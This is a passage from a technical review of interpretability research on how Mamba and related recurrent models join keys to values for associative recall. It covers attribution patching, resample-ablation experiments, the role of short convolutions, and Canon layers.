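Edge attribution patching gives a list of the layers whose outputs layer 39 uses. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) because patching each connection separately takes too long. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. It estimates the effect of corrupting a connection by multiplying the difference between the corrupted and clean values by the gradient. This treats the output as a straight line between the two values. Suppose a connection carries the number e, the output is e², and corruption changes e from 1 to 2. The true change is 4 - 1 = 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. In a small transformer that completes documentation for computer code, Syed and colleagues found a weak match between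 estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the real effects. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better overall than a slower search that used real patches.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the patch, and corrects for it by adding a term for the curvature of the output. This term is half the second derivative times the squared change. In the example, the second derivative is 2 and the squared change is 1, so the term adds 1 to the estimate and makes the estimate exact. In a transformer with 8 billion parameters, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

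Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used an older remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. The gradients of e² at e = 1, 1.5 and 2 are 2, 3 and 4. Their average, 3, equals the actual change in e² between 1 and 2. Averaging can also help with redundant layers. Suppose layers P and Q each contribute 1, and the output is their sum but can't exceed 1. In the clean run the sum is 2, so a small change to either layer's contribution doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a method that uses only the clean-run gradient misses both layers. As both contributions shrink together from 1 to 0, each gradient becomes 1 once the sum drops below 1, so each layer has an average gradient of about 0.5.

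The original method adds up each connection's scores over all positions, so a positive score at one name can cancel a negative one at another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this for the names task in GPT-2 small. Preventing the cancellation replaced 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with about 4% when they only changed the sample of prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso avoided the problem by keeping a separate score for each position. The reduced circuit contained these connections into layer 39:

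| Position | Earlier layers connected to layer 39 |
|---|---|
| First name | All except 2 |
| Second name | All except 34 |
| Third name | All except 34 |
| Fourth name | All except 1, 31, 32 and 34 |
| Fifth name | All except 2, 31, 32 and 34 |
| "and" after the second name | 34 |
| "and" after the fourth name | 31, 32 and 34 |
| Final position | 28, 29, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 38 |

The connections at the names don't show that any mixing took place. Haklay and colleagues point out that the formula covers only connections between two components at the same position. In Mamba, information moves between positions inside a layer. A connection from layer 20 to layer 39 at "Isaac" means that layer 20 added something useful there, which could be information about "Isaac" alone.

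The last three rows give better evidence of earlier mixing, because the words "and" and "to" are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. If no layer before 39 had mixed tokens, each of those layers would produce the same output at these positions in both runs, and the difference in the formula would be zero. These connections scored high enough to stay in the circuit, so information about the altered name must have reached those positions before layer 39. How much that information contributes to the answer is less certain, because the scores are estimates.

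Layer 34 may be one of the layers that moved the name. At the fourth name, layer 34 receives a connection from layer 32 but sends none to later layers. At the next position, "and", it sends a connection to layer 39. Either a shifted write inside layer 34 or a convolution that passed the name directly to the layer's output would produce this pattern. Patching the terms of layer 34's convolution separately, as in the experiment on layer 39, would test these explanations.

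### Removing the earlier text

A simpler test for mixing is to delete the earlier text and see whether a token's vector changes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with a transformer in the fifth post of its *Fact Finding* series (2023), to find out whether early layers mainly process nearby tokens. The team took passages from the Pile, kept only the last few tokens before a chosen point, and compared the residual stream there with the one from the full text.

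The comparison used cosine similarity after subtracting the average vector over all tokens. Without the subtraction, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a similarity of 0.98, almost entirely because of the 10 they share. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), which point in opposite directions.

With five tokens of context, similarity was high in the first layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then changed little until a small rise in the last layer. It was below 1 even in the early layers, so some information from further back had already arrived. Keeping only the current token and the start-of-text marker gave much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even just after layer 0, so layer 0 was already bringing in neighbouring tokens. With ten tokens of context, similarity after layer 0 was extremely high for most ordinary words and word pieces,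 lower for very common words, and lower still for punctuation.

In mamba-370m, the same test could compare the vector at the fourth name, just before layer 39, with and without the first half of the prompt. If the earlier layers never mixed tokens, the two vectors would be identical, so any difference would prove that they had. But the test wouldn't show whether the model uses the difference. A vector can keep a similarity of 0.99 and still lose the one feature that marks a name as repeated, or change a lot for reasons unrelated to the names. For example, Google DeepMind's team suspects that some full stops near the start of a text have unusually large vectors, and that cutting the text changes which ones do.

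In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba models and transformers prompts of about 2,000 tokens and, without changing the text, measured how similar the vectors at different positions were in each layer. In Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, the average similarity was about 10% until around layer 40 and then rose to 70% by the last layer. In the transformer GPT-Neo, it was about 90% through most of the layers and fell to roughly 30% near the end.

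They also compared each token's vector at one layer with its vector at the next. In GPT-Neo the two were nearly identical until the last layers. In Mamba-2.8B the similarity started at about 30%, fell to zero or below at layers 30 and 41, and ended at about 60%. A third measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two layers arrange all the tokens relative to one another. For both large Mamba models in the study, it varied between 20% and 70% until layer 51, then rose to 90%.

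These measures are correlational, so they can't show that Mamba keeps tokens separate until late and then mixes them. Two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If a layer adds (3, 3) at both positions, the vectors become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96, although no information has moved between them. Mixing can also leave similarity unchanged. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a layer copies the first token's 1 into the third entry of the second vector, the second vector becomes (0, 1, 1). It now contains information about the first token, but the similarity is still 0. Hoang and colleagues also didn't subtract the average vector before calculating these cosines, so part of the similarity may come from a component that all tokens share.

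Hoang and colleagues' probes give better evidence of early mixing. They trained a classifier on the final token's vector to identify which of many documents or key-value pairs held the answer. The classifier could do this only if information from earlier in the prompt had reached that position. Accuracy peaked between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba2-2.7B, and at around layer 28 or later in Mamba-2.8B. In these models, information that identifies the right entry therefore reaches the final position well before the last layers, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it to answer.

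## Recalling a repeated pair: where the key is joined to its value

In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", each letter is a key and the number after it is its value. The last token repeats the key C, so the model should predict 3, a task called associative recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that 1.7% of tokens in a 16-million-token sample of ordinary text completed a rare pair that had already occurred, compared with 6.4% in *Zoology*. On these tokens, four models with fixed-size states had perplexities about 13% to 25% higher than a model with attention. All the models did about equally badly when a pair first appeared, so the gap comes from retrieving the pair later.

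The model has to join the key C to its value 3 before an attention layer at the final position can use C to find 3. Without this step, the layer can match C with the earlier C, but the vector there doesn't contain 3, and the vector that does contain 3 has no information about C.

Transformers generally do this with two attention layers. In one layer, each position copies in the previous token, so the vector at "3" also records that C came before it. In a later layer, the final C attends to that position because it records a preceding C, and copies the "3". Researchers call this two-step process induction.

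A single Mamba layer could perform both steps, because its convolution can join neighbouring tokens and its state can carry the pair to the end of the text. Two groups of researchers have looked for where Mamba models join the key and the value, one in a pretrained model and the other in small models trained only on recall.

### Tracing the answer back through mamba-130m

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer in mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Each prompt contained a token A followed by a token B, then other tokens, then a second A, so the right answer was B. The two As were 8 to 128 positions apart. In the corrupted prompts, either B or the first A was a different token. For each patch, they measured how far the logit of B moved, averaged over 128 random prompts.

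They first replaced recurrent states, one layer at a time, swapping the state just before the second A for the state from a prompt with a different B. The change could affect anything later except the states of other layers. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8 to 10 points at every distance. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, which shrank from 2.0 points at a distance of 8 to 0.7 at 128. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, although patching layer 12 also lowered the logit by about 2 points at the two longest distances.

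Layer 17 builds its state from its SSM inputs, so Wang and colleagues next replaced these inputs one position at a time. Only the input at the token after B mattered. The convolution computes that input from the token after B, B itself, A and the token before A. Finally, they patched the convolution's terms separately. The table shows how much each patch in layer 17 changed B's logit at three of the five distances.

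| Patched part of layer 17 | Altered token | Distance 8 | Distance 32 | Distance 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State just before the second A | B | -9.65 | -8.73 | -8.44 |
| SSM input at B | B | 0.00 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| SSM input at the token after B | B | -9.69 | -16.84 | -9.13 |
| Convolution term for B | B | -9.11 | -13.95 | -9.50 |
| Convolution term for A | A | -8.27 | -11.35 | -8.96 |
| Convolution term for B | A | -0.88 | 0.72 | -0.54 |

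Each test used new random prompts, so the differences between the large effects may not mean much, but their position is clear. Layer 17 writes the pair into its state one position after the value, when the key is two tokens back. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shifted write for names in layer 39 of mamba-370m, and Wang and colleagues saw it in mamba-130m on a names task.

The last row of the table helps show whether earlier layers had already joined the two tokens. If they had, patching the term for B would lower the logit when A is altered. Patching B's term never lowered the logit by more than 1.5 points, whereas patching A's term lowered it by 8 to 11. Earlier layers may do a little of the joining, but layer 17's convolution does most of it.

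Altering the first A also shows that the model uses the key to find the value. B and the final A are still in the prompt in that test, so the change would do little harm if layer 17 only kept a list of the tokens it had seen.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. Both join each token to the one before it and store the result for a later token to find. But a transformer joins the tokens in one layer and searches for the stored result in another, while mamba-130m does both mainly in layer 17. In a transformer, the final token also reads the value from the value's own position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure how similar the two circuits are.

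Sunku Mohan and colleagues instead looked for induction by comparing Mamba's recurrent states at matching positions in repeated sequences. The states had a high cosine similarity, which the researchers interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern. This is weak evidence of induction, because two states that have just received the same tokens tend to be similar anyway. The researchers also say Mamba needs more context than a transformer to recognize the pattern, but in the patching experiments, a single earlier copy of the pair, eight tokens back, had a large effect on the answer.

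### Corrupting the key and restoring it

A pretrained model could have learned the shifted write for some purpose unrelated to recall. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on recall alone. Each prompt had 32 key-value pairs, a divider token and one key to look up. There were 8,192 possible keys and values.

They trained two-layer models of seven architectures, with widths from 16 to 256, on about 100,000 examples, and chose the best learning rate for each. The architectures were attention, Mamba, DeltaNet, H3, Hyena, BaseConv and Based. BaseConv is a simple gated convolutional model. Based has a short gated convolution in layer 0 and linear attention in layer 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so it can run as a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state.

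To find out how each model solved the task, Arora and colleagues used resample ablation to remove the key. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", this means changing the first C to another letter, so that the final C has nothing to match. They then restored the clean vector at one position between layers 0 and 1 and checked whether the right answer returned.

The position where restoring the vector brings back the answer shows how far the information has moved by the end of layer 0. If it is the first C, the information about the key hasn't moved, and layer 1 must retrieve the answer. If it is the "3", layer 0 has joined the key to its value, as in a transformer. If it is the final C, layer 0 has already moved the answer to the final position.

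These are the average probabilities that the models of width 256 gave to the right answer:

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
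| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The Based model reached its highest score, 98.9%, at a width of 128. Guessing among the 32 values in the prompt would give 3.1%, so BaseConv and H3 learned little or nothing, and the restoration test can't show much about them.

Attention and Based recovered fully at the value, so both used induction across two layers. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recovered only at the final position. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval, because layer 0 moved the answer there without first storing the joined pair at the value for layer 1 to retrieve. One Mamba model, of width 32, recovered at the key instead, so layer 1 did the retrieval.

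Tests of one-layer models confirmed that a single Mamba layer is enough. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered 96% of prompts correctly, compared with 91% for the two-layer version. One-layer Attention and Based models failed. Three-layer Mamba models usually retrieved the answer in layer 0, sometimes in the last layer and never in the middle one.

### Inside a single Mamba layer

Mamba therefore seemed not to use induction. But the test examined only the vectors passed between layers, so it would miss a pair joined and looked up within the same layer. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on the output of each layer's convolution, before that output entered the recurrent state.

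In nine of the ten Mamba models with reasonable performance, restoring the output of layer 0's convolution at the key after the value brought the answer back, and restoring it at the value did not. In the example, information about C enters the state at F, two positions after C and one after 3. The tenth model moved information about the key to the value's position in layer 1.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses induction, because its convolution joins the key to the value and its SSM then retrieves the value. This test altered only the key, so it doesn't directly show that 3 also reaches F. But a Mamba layer uses the convolved input at a single position to compute both what it writes and where it writes it, so it would be hard to store C together with 3 unless both were at that position. Wang and colleagues altered the two tokens separately in mamba-130m and found that both reached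 the same position.

For layer 39, it remained partly unclear whether the layer's own convolution or an earlier layer had joined the tokens. In these nine models, layer 0's own convolution must have joined them, because layer 0 receives bare embeddings that no earlier layer can have mixed.

Arora and colleagues also varied the width of Mamba's convolution. Mamba learned the task with a width of 2, 3 or 4, but scored close to zero with a width of 1 or no convolution. A convolution of width 1 combines a token only with itself, so it can't join a key to a value. The Based model also failed when a long convolution replaced its short one. But a short convolution doesn't guarantee success, since Hyena has one of width 3 and reached only 29.9%.

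Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found the same threshold by simplifying a one-layer Mamba step by step and retraining it each time. The task had 16 pairs and asked for several values in each prompt. Accuracy stayed at 100% after they removed the decay, the gate and the SiLU and cut the convolution's width from 4 to 2. At width 1, accuracy fell to 6%, the rate expected from guessing among the 16 values. The state still contained the values, but not which key each one belonged to.

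One layer isn't enough for every kind of recall. Koren and colleagues also tested prompts in which the same key appeared several times with different values and the latest value was the right answer. Simplified one-layer models without decay did no better than guessing among the key's values, because every value went into the same place in the state. Two-layer models could solve this task. The first layer can read out the old value, and the second can add the difference between the new value and the old one to its state, so that the new value replaces the old one.

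In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) found that a short convolution raised recall accuracy by about 50 percentage points in two families of recurrent model.

### When the value is not next to the key

In "A 2 C 3", each value comes right after its key, so a convolution can join them by position alone. In ordinary text, the distance varies. "Chicken" comes two words after "John" in "John had chicken" and three in "John had some chicken".

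Arora and colleagues designed a task called Associative Treecall to test recall when the distance between a key and its value varies. A random grammar generates each string, and its rules give the string a hidden tree structure. Every rule replaces one symbol with a sequence, whose last symbol is the parent of the others. If one rule turns S into "a X d" and another turns X into "b c", the resulting string is "a b c d", in which c is the parent of b, and d is the parent of a and c. The model receives the string and one symbol from it, and has to output that symbol's parent. In this example, the parent of b is one token later and the parent of a is three tokens later.

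Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width. The restoration test gave much the same pattern as before. Attention, Based and BaseConv recovered mainly at the value, which is now the parent. BaseConv had failed at ordinary recall. The other architectures recovered at the key or at the final position.

Removing the convolutions had a different effect here. At width 256, Mamba without convolutions still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based and 89.7% for BaseConv. It now recovered mainly at the value. Layer 0 used its recurrent state to carry information about the key to the value's position, and layer 1 then retrieved the value, much as the two attention layers of a transformer do.

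Some of this performance comes from memorising which parents are more likely in the grammar. An attention model with only one layer, which can't do ordinary recall, answered 75% of these prompts correctly. When Arora and colleagues held a fifth of the possible question-answer pairs out of training, an attention model scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on the new ones. Memorisation has less effect on the restoration test, which corrupts the key and measures how much of the resulting loss the model recovers.

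It isn't clear why Mamba learned a two-layer solution for this task but not for ordinary recall, since the equations allow one for both. Without a convolution, layer 0 could take a large step at every key, so that its state held only that key. It could then take a very small step at every value, which would keep the key in the state while the layer read it out. The vector at "3" would then contain information about C, and layer 1 could store the two together. Mamba's failure at ordinary recall without convolutions therefore shows only that training didn't produce such weights. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer solution may explain similar mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural language, where other researchers have found the two steps in separate layers (covered in a later section).

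### A shift that recall does not need

The shifted write is puzzling because these experiments also show that recall works without it. In the first layer, each vector contains information about only one token, so the convolution can join C and 3 only at a position where its window includes both. This table shows the windows for "A 2 C 3 F 9":

| Current token | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
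| 3 | C 3 | 2 C 3 | A 2 C 3 |
| F | 3 F | C 3 F | 2 C 3 F |
| 9 | F 9 | 3 F 9 | C 3 F 9 |

A window of width 2 includes both the key and its value only at the value, "3". One-layer models with this width reach 100% accuracy, so they must write the pair at the value's position. But nine of Arora and colleagues' ten models, which had the usual width of 4, wrote the pair one position later.

Koren and colleagues describe a circuit without the shift. The layer makes two copies of each token's vector. The convolution moves one copy forward by one position and leaves the other in place, so the SSM receives the previous token and the current token together. B_t depends on the previous token, which serves as the key, and C_t depends on the current token, which serves as the query. Without decay, the output at position t is

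y_t = sum over s of x_s × match(x_(s-1), x_t)

where s runs over all positions up to t. If every token has its own dimension, the match is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. When the final C is the query, the only match is at "3", because C came just before it, so the output is 3.

Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so different tokens match slightly and each stored pair adds some noise. For a model of width D with N state entries per channel, F pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, Koren and colleagues estimate the accuracy as

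Φ(√(ND / (1.25F + N)) - √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N = 16, D = 64, 16 pairs and 128 tokens, this gives 99%. Halving D lowers it to 74%. The accuracy of trained models followed this curve closely.

According to this formula, the state must grow roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) had already given exact solutions to the task, but Koren and colleagues point out that the one for Mamba needs a separate state entry for every possible key. They also prove that no fixed-size state can improve on their own circuit's growth rate by more than a constant factor. Since that circuit writes each pair at the value's own position, the shift can't be necessary for using the state efficiently.

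The weights of the trained models closely matched this circuit. But those models had a convolution of width 2, so they had no other way to join the tokens. The same analysis of models with a convolution of width 4 would show whether they use the shift even in this simplified form.

None of the three groups that found the shift explains it. Wang and colleagues say they don't know why it forms or what it is for, and Arora and colleagues just call it unusual. Their results make some explanations unlikely, including chance. With a width of 4, the pair fits into three windows, at "3", "F" and "9". If each of the ten models used one of these at random, nine or more would use "F" only about once in 2,800 attempts. The models weren't fully independent, since they learned the same task and differed only in width and learning rate, but such a strong bias toward "F" probably has a cause.

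The shift also doesn't depend on natural language, because Arora and colleagues' models processed only keys and values. It doesn't depend on depth either, since it appears in layer 0 of those models, layer 17 of mamba-130m and layer 39 of mamba-370m. The cause is therefore more likely to be the design of the Mamba layer, or how training adjusts it.

The delay seems harmless. If a prompt contains "C 3 C", the shifted write stores the first C and 3 at the position of the second C, which is also where the model must produce the answer. A Mamba layer updates its state before reading it, so the pair is available in time.

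The shift might help by giving each token in the window a separate role. In the first version of Mamba, the same convolved input determines what the layer writes, where it writes and what it looks up. With the shift, the value comes from one token back, the key from two tokens back and the query from the current token. Without it, the current token has to provide the value at some positions and the query at others. Koren and colleagues' models do this without losing accuracy, so separate roles could at most make the solution easier to learn.

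No one appears to have tested this explanation. Mamba-2 could be used to test it, because it has separate convolution filters for the value, the key and the query. If sharing a single convolved input causes the shift, Mamba-2 should show it less often. Another test would be to repeat Koren and colleagues' step-by-step simplification at a width of 4 and check where each model writes the pair. If removing the gate eliminated the shift, for example, the gate would be part of the cause.

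## What happens when short convolutions are removed or added

In small Mamba models, patching showed that the short convolution joins a key to its value. A simpler experiment is to train the same model with and without a convolution and compare the scores. This works even for models with billions of parameters, but it measures only how much the convolution helps, not what information it carries. A model without a convolution may learn to send the same information another way, and adding one may improve scores for reasons unrelated to moving information between tokens.

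Comparing two existing architectures is even less useful, because they usually differ in several ways. Boesch and Wee avoided this problem by changing one component at a time.

### The same state with and without a convolution

The experiment used one-layer recurrent models with about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 state entries each. A model read 32 key-value pairs, then one of the keys followed by a blank, and had to fill the blank with that key's value. Each value was one of 26 tokens, chosen at random for every sequence. A model that copied a random value from the prompt would be right about 7% of the time.

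The convolution had a width of 4 and acted on the query, key and value projections. It added about 500 parameters and left the state at 1,024 entries, but generating text also requires storing the convolution's last three inputs.

Boesch and Wee tested the convolution with Mamba-2's update rule and several others. Before a delta-rule layer stores a value under a key, it looks up what its state returns for that key. It then adds only the difference, so the new value replaces the old one. If the state returns 2 and the new value is 5, the layer adds 3, and a later lookup gives 5 instead of the 7 that would result from adding 5. A gated delta-rule layer also shrinks its old state at every token, as Mamba-2 does. RWKV-7 has a similar removal step, which Boesch and Wee could switch off.

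These are the average accuracies over 10 or 20 runs:

| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated delta rule | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 without the removal step | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

The convolution raised accuracy by 34 to 57 percentage points. To check whether models were using the pairs in the prompt, Boesch and Wee gave each key a different value and counted how often a model still produced the old one. The gated delta-rule model with a convolution did so 3.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among 26 values, so it was using the pairs.

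In RWKV-7, the removal step cuts the error rate from 61.0% to 34.7% without a convolution, and from 4.2% to 0.8% with one. The gain is smaller in percentage points with a convolution (3 rather than 26) because accuracy is already near 100%, but the relative reduction in errors is larger (81% rather than 43%). By this relative measure, the removal step matters more when the model has a convolution, so the two may do different jobs.

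The convolution could help with this task in two places. It can bring the key into the value's position, as it does in the Mamba models that researchers have patched. It can also bring the key that the model has to look up into the blank's position, which matters because the blank is the same for every question. A prompt that ends with the key doesn't need this second step, so the task may exaggerate how much ordinary recall depends on the convolution. Disabling the convolution only at the values, and then only at the blanks, would separate the two effects.

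The benefit of a short convolution also depends on how large the state is relative to the number of key-value pairs. With 8 pairs, every model solved the task except Mamba-2 without a convolution, which scored 58.2%. With 16 times as much state, every model solved it at every number of pairs, so the models without convolutions must have joined keys and values in some other way.

### How much better training can recover

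Okpekpe and Orvieto found in training runs that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates. According to Boesch and Wee, they also found that a well-chosen learning rate restores much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. Poor tuning might therefore explain part of the gap in the table.

Boesch and Wee trained the models without convolutions at three learning rates. The gated delta-rule model's best result without a convolution rose from 51.8% to 87.0%. With a convolution and the same tuning, it reached 99.9%, so the gap shrank from about 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 scored at most 17.2% without a convolution, compared with 59.2% with one.

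The equations suggest why the delta rule works better without a convolution. B_t in Mamba-2, or the key in a delta-rule layer, can be thought of as an address under which the layer stores some content. Without a convolution, the address and the content both come from the current token. For the pair "C 3", Mamba-2 stores C under C's address and 3 under 3's address, and nothing in the state links them. A delta-rule layer first reads what the state returns for the current address, then writes a correction that depends on the result. If the addresses of C and 3 overlap, the layer reads some of C when it processes 3, so what it writes under 3's address depends on C. This can link the two tokens, but only patching could show whether the trained models use the link.

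The result for Mamba-2 is less certain, because three learning rates could easily miss a narrow range that works. Boesch and Wee also tested Mamba-2 without a convolution only in their own implementation, which learns less well than the official one. With its convolution and the same amount of state, the official version scored 86.7%, and 95.5% after tuning.

Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on training alone. Two-layer models read only four key-value pairs, then distracting tokens, then the key to look up. Three kinds of recurrent model scored between 1.4% and 2.3%, while an attention model scored 100% and guessing would score 1.9%.

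Boesch and Wee think this failure happened because the distractors overwrote the pairs. Each training sequence had only one answer to predict, which gave little information about which tokens to store and which to ignore. Lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because the delta-rule model had handled 32 pairs with a smaller state. Decay isn't a good explanation either, since the models did no better with sequences of 64 tokens than with 256.

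Training the same architecture with distances between the pairs and the question that varied from zero up to the full distance raised accuracy at the full distance from 2.1% to 100% in the best runs. With this curriculum, 7 of 10 runs scored above 80%. Putting several questions in each sequence without varying the distance worked in only 1 of 10 runs.

These models already had a convolution, and they read the text in both directions, which a next-token language model can't do. But a left-to-right version also succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when Boesch and Wee combined the curriculum with several questions per sequence. The architecture could therefore already carry information from the pairs to the final position, but models didn't learn to do this with ordinary training.

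Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, training with randomly chosen distances failed in all nine attempts, but gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six attempts, while increasing it only as long as the model kept answering correctly worked in all six.

Models trained with the curriculum still needed the convolution, at least in a harder version of the task whose distractors reused the original keys with new values. When the distance increased gradually during training, 9 of 10 models with a convolution learned to give the original value, and none of the 10 without one did. A different learning rate might change that result, as it did for the delta-rule model on the simpler task.

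### Canon layers

The convolution in a Mamba layer sits just before the recurrent state, but it could go elsewhere. In most language models, each attention or recurrent layer comes with an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. Allen-Zhu puts short convolutions around both parts and calls them Canon layers, after the musical form in which one melody enters several times with a delay. For each channel, a Canon layer computes

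h'_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_1 h_(t-1) + w_2 h_(t-2) + w_3 h_(t-3)

The first h_t passes the current vector along unchanged, and the convolution adds to it. There are four insertion points:

| Name | Position of the convolution |
|---|---|
| A | Before the attention or recurrent layer |
| B | Inside that layer, on its projections |
| C | Before the MLP |
| D | Inside the MLP, before its non-linear function |

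Mamba's own convolution is at point B but lacks the extra h_t. With Canon layers at all four points, each layer can bring in information from 12 positions back, so the convolutions of a 32-layer model reach 385 positions in total.

In a transformer with Canon layers, deleting the attention weight from one token to its neighbour leaves several other routes between them open, including one inside the MLP. Researchers tracing information through such a model therefore can't rely on the usual assumption that only attention moves it between positions.

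Allen-Zhu trained small transformers to copy 500 tokens. A one-layer model needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer model needed only 16. With Canon layers, which are short convolutions, a one-layer model also succeeded at a width of 16. This fits the idea that a convolution can take over the first step of induction from an attention layer.

But Canon layers also help where combining neighbouring tokens is not the main difficulty. In one of Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks, the prompt lists links between items and the model must follow several in a row. If A leads to F and F leads to C, two steps from A lead to C. Canon layers let transformers follow chains two to four times as long. With them, gated linear attention, a simple recurrent layer that shrinks its state and adds each new key-value pair, went from following one step to following four.

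Saving one attention layer can't explain such a large gain. Allen-Zhu found that using Canon layers only in the first layer produced just a small part of the gain. In some cases, the model learned to follow a single link equally fast with and without Canon layers, and the advantage appeared only with longer chains. He argues that the convolutions mainly speed up learning. Training adjusts lower layers and earlier positions according to errors made later, and a convolution gives this error signal a direct route back to neighbouring tokens. He expects an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

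The first-layer result shows that joining neighbouring tokens once, at the bottom of the model, is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the error signal, because convolutions in higher layers may also combine information that doesn't exist lower down. Either way, a higher score wouldn't show whether the trained model sends the answer itself through the convolutions.

The position of the convolution also often matters little. When Allen-Zhu removed the built-in convolution from Mamba-2, its performance fell to that of gated linear attention without one, but convolutions at positions A, C and D often worked as well as the built-in one at B. In a model with convolutions only at A, C and D, the tokens would already be mixed when they reached the recurrent layer. An experiment like the one on layer 39 of mamba-370m would then show the tokens being joined outside the layer that stores the pair,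 even if the model used the same method of recall.

### Sixty-four larger models

Allen-Zhu later tested Canon layers in 64 training runs, with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens of text. He trained transformers in 16 runs and Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet in the other 48, trying two or three learning rates for each design. The recurrent models all kept their built-in convolutions, so their runs measure the effect of adding more convolutions.

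With Canon layers, the transformers with 8 billion parameters needed about 28% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. However, Allen-Zhu also changed the position encoding of these transformers, so the reductions can't be attributed to Canon layers alone.

In the recurrent models, the extra convolutions nearly removed the difference between the two update rules. The table gives average scores on 13 standard benchmarks for Allen-Zhu's improved versions of both models.

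| Parameters | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Gated linear attention with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

With Canon layers, the two models' training losses were also almost identical from step to step, though Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at the largest size. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may mostly help a model use the last few tokens, which a convolution does more directly.

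The delta rule can link neighbouring tokens, so Canon layers could plausibly take over that role. But two components can raise the same benchmark score by different means, and these benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in the weights. One test would be to corrupt only the previous token's contribution to the delta rule's correction, in models with and without Canon layers. If Canon layers do take over the role, the corruption should do less harm in the models that have them.

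Even with Canon layers, the recurrent models didn't retrieve information reliably. Allen-Zhu put five sentences such as "<Name> was born in the year of 1987" among unrelated Wikipedia text and asked for one person's birth year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the recurrent models with 8 billion parameters scored between 94.9% and 98.2%, and the weakest recurrent model scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model of any size exceeded 73.3%.

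Each recurrent layer of the largest models has about a million state entries, far more than five names and years require. The convolutions have a combined reach of 385 positions, so they can't cover these distances by themselves. The same models scored at least 99.4% at finding an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu thinks the models store such sentences because they stand out from the text. If so, the failure on birth years may begin with how strongly the model stores each sentence, as with the phone numbers that Yarden and colleagues marked with the word "target".

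Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that more training or better data would help. Boesch and Wee's curriculum makes that more likely, though their models were tiny and trained on a single task.

### Filters that change with the text

A short convolution normally gives the previous token the same weight in every sentence. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, let the model compute the weights afresh at each position:

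y_t = w_0(t) x_t + w_1(t) x_(t-1) + w_2(t) x_(t-2) + w_3(t) x_(t-3)

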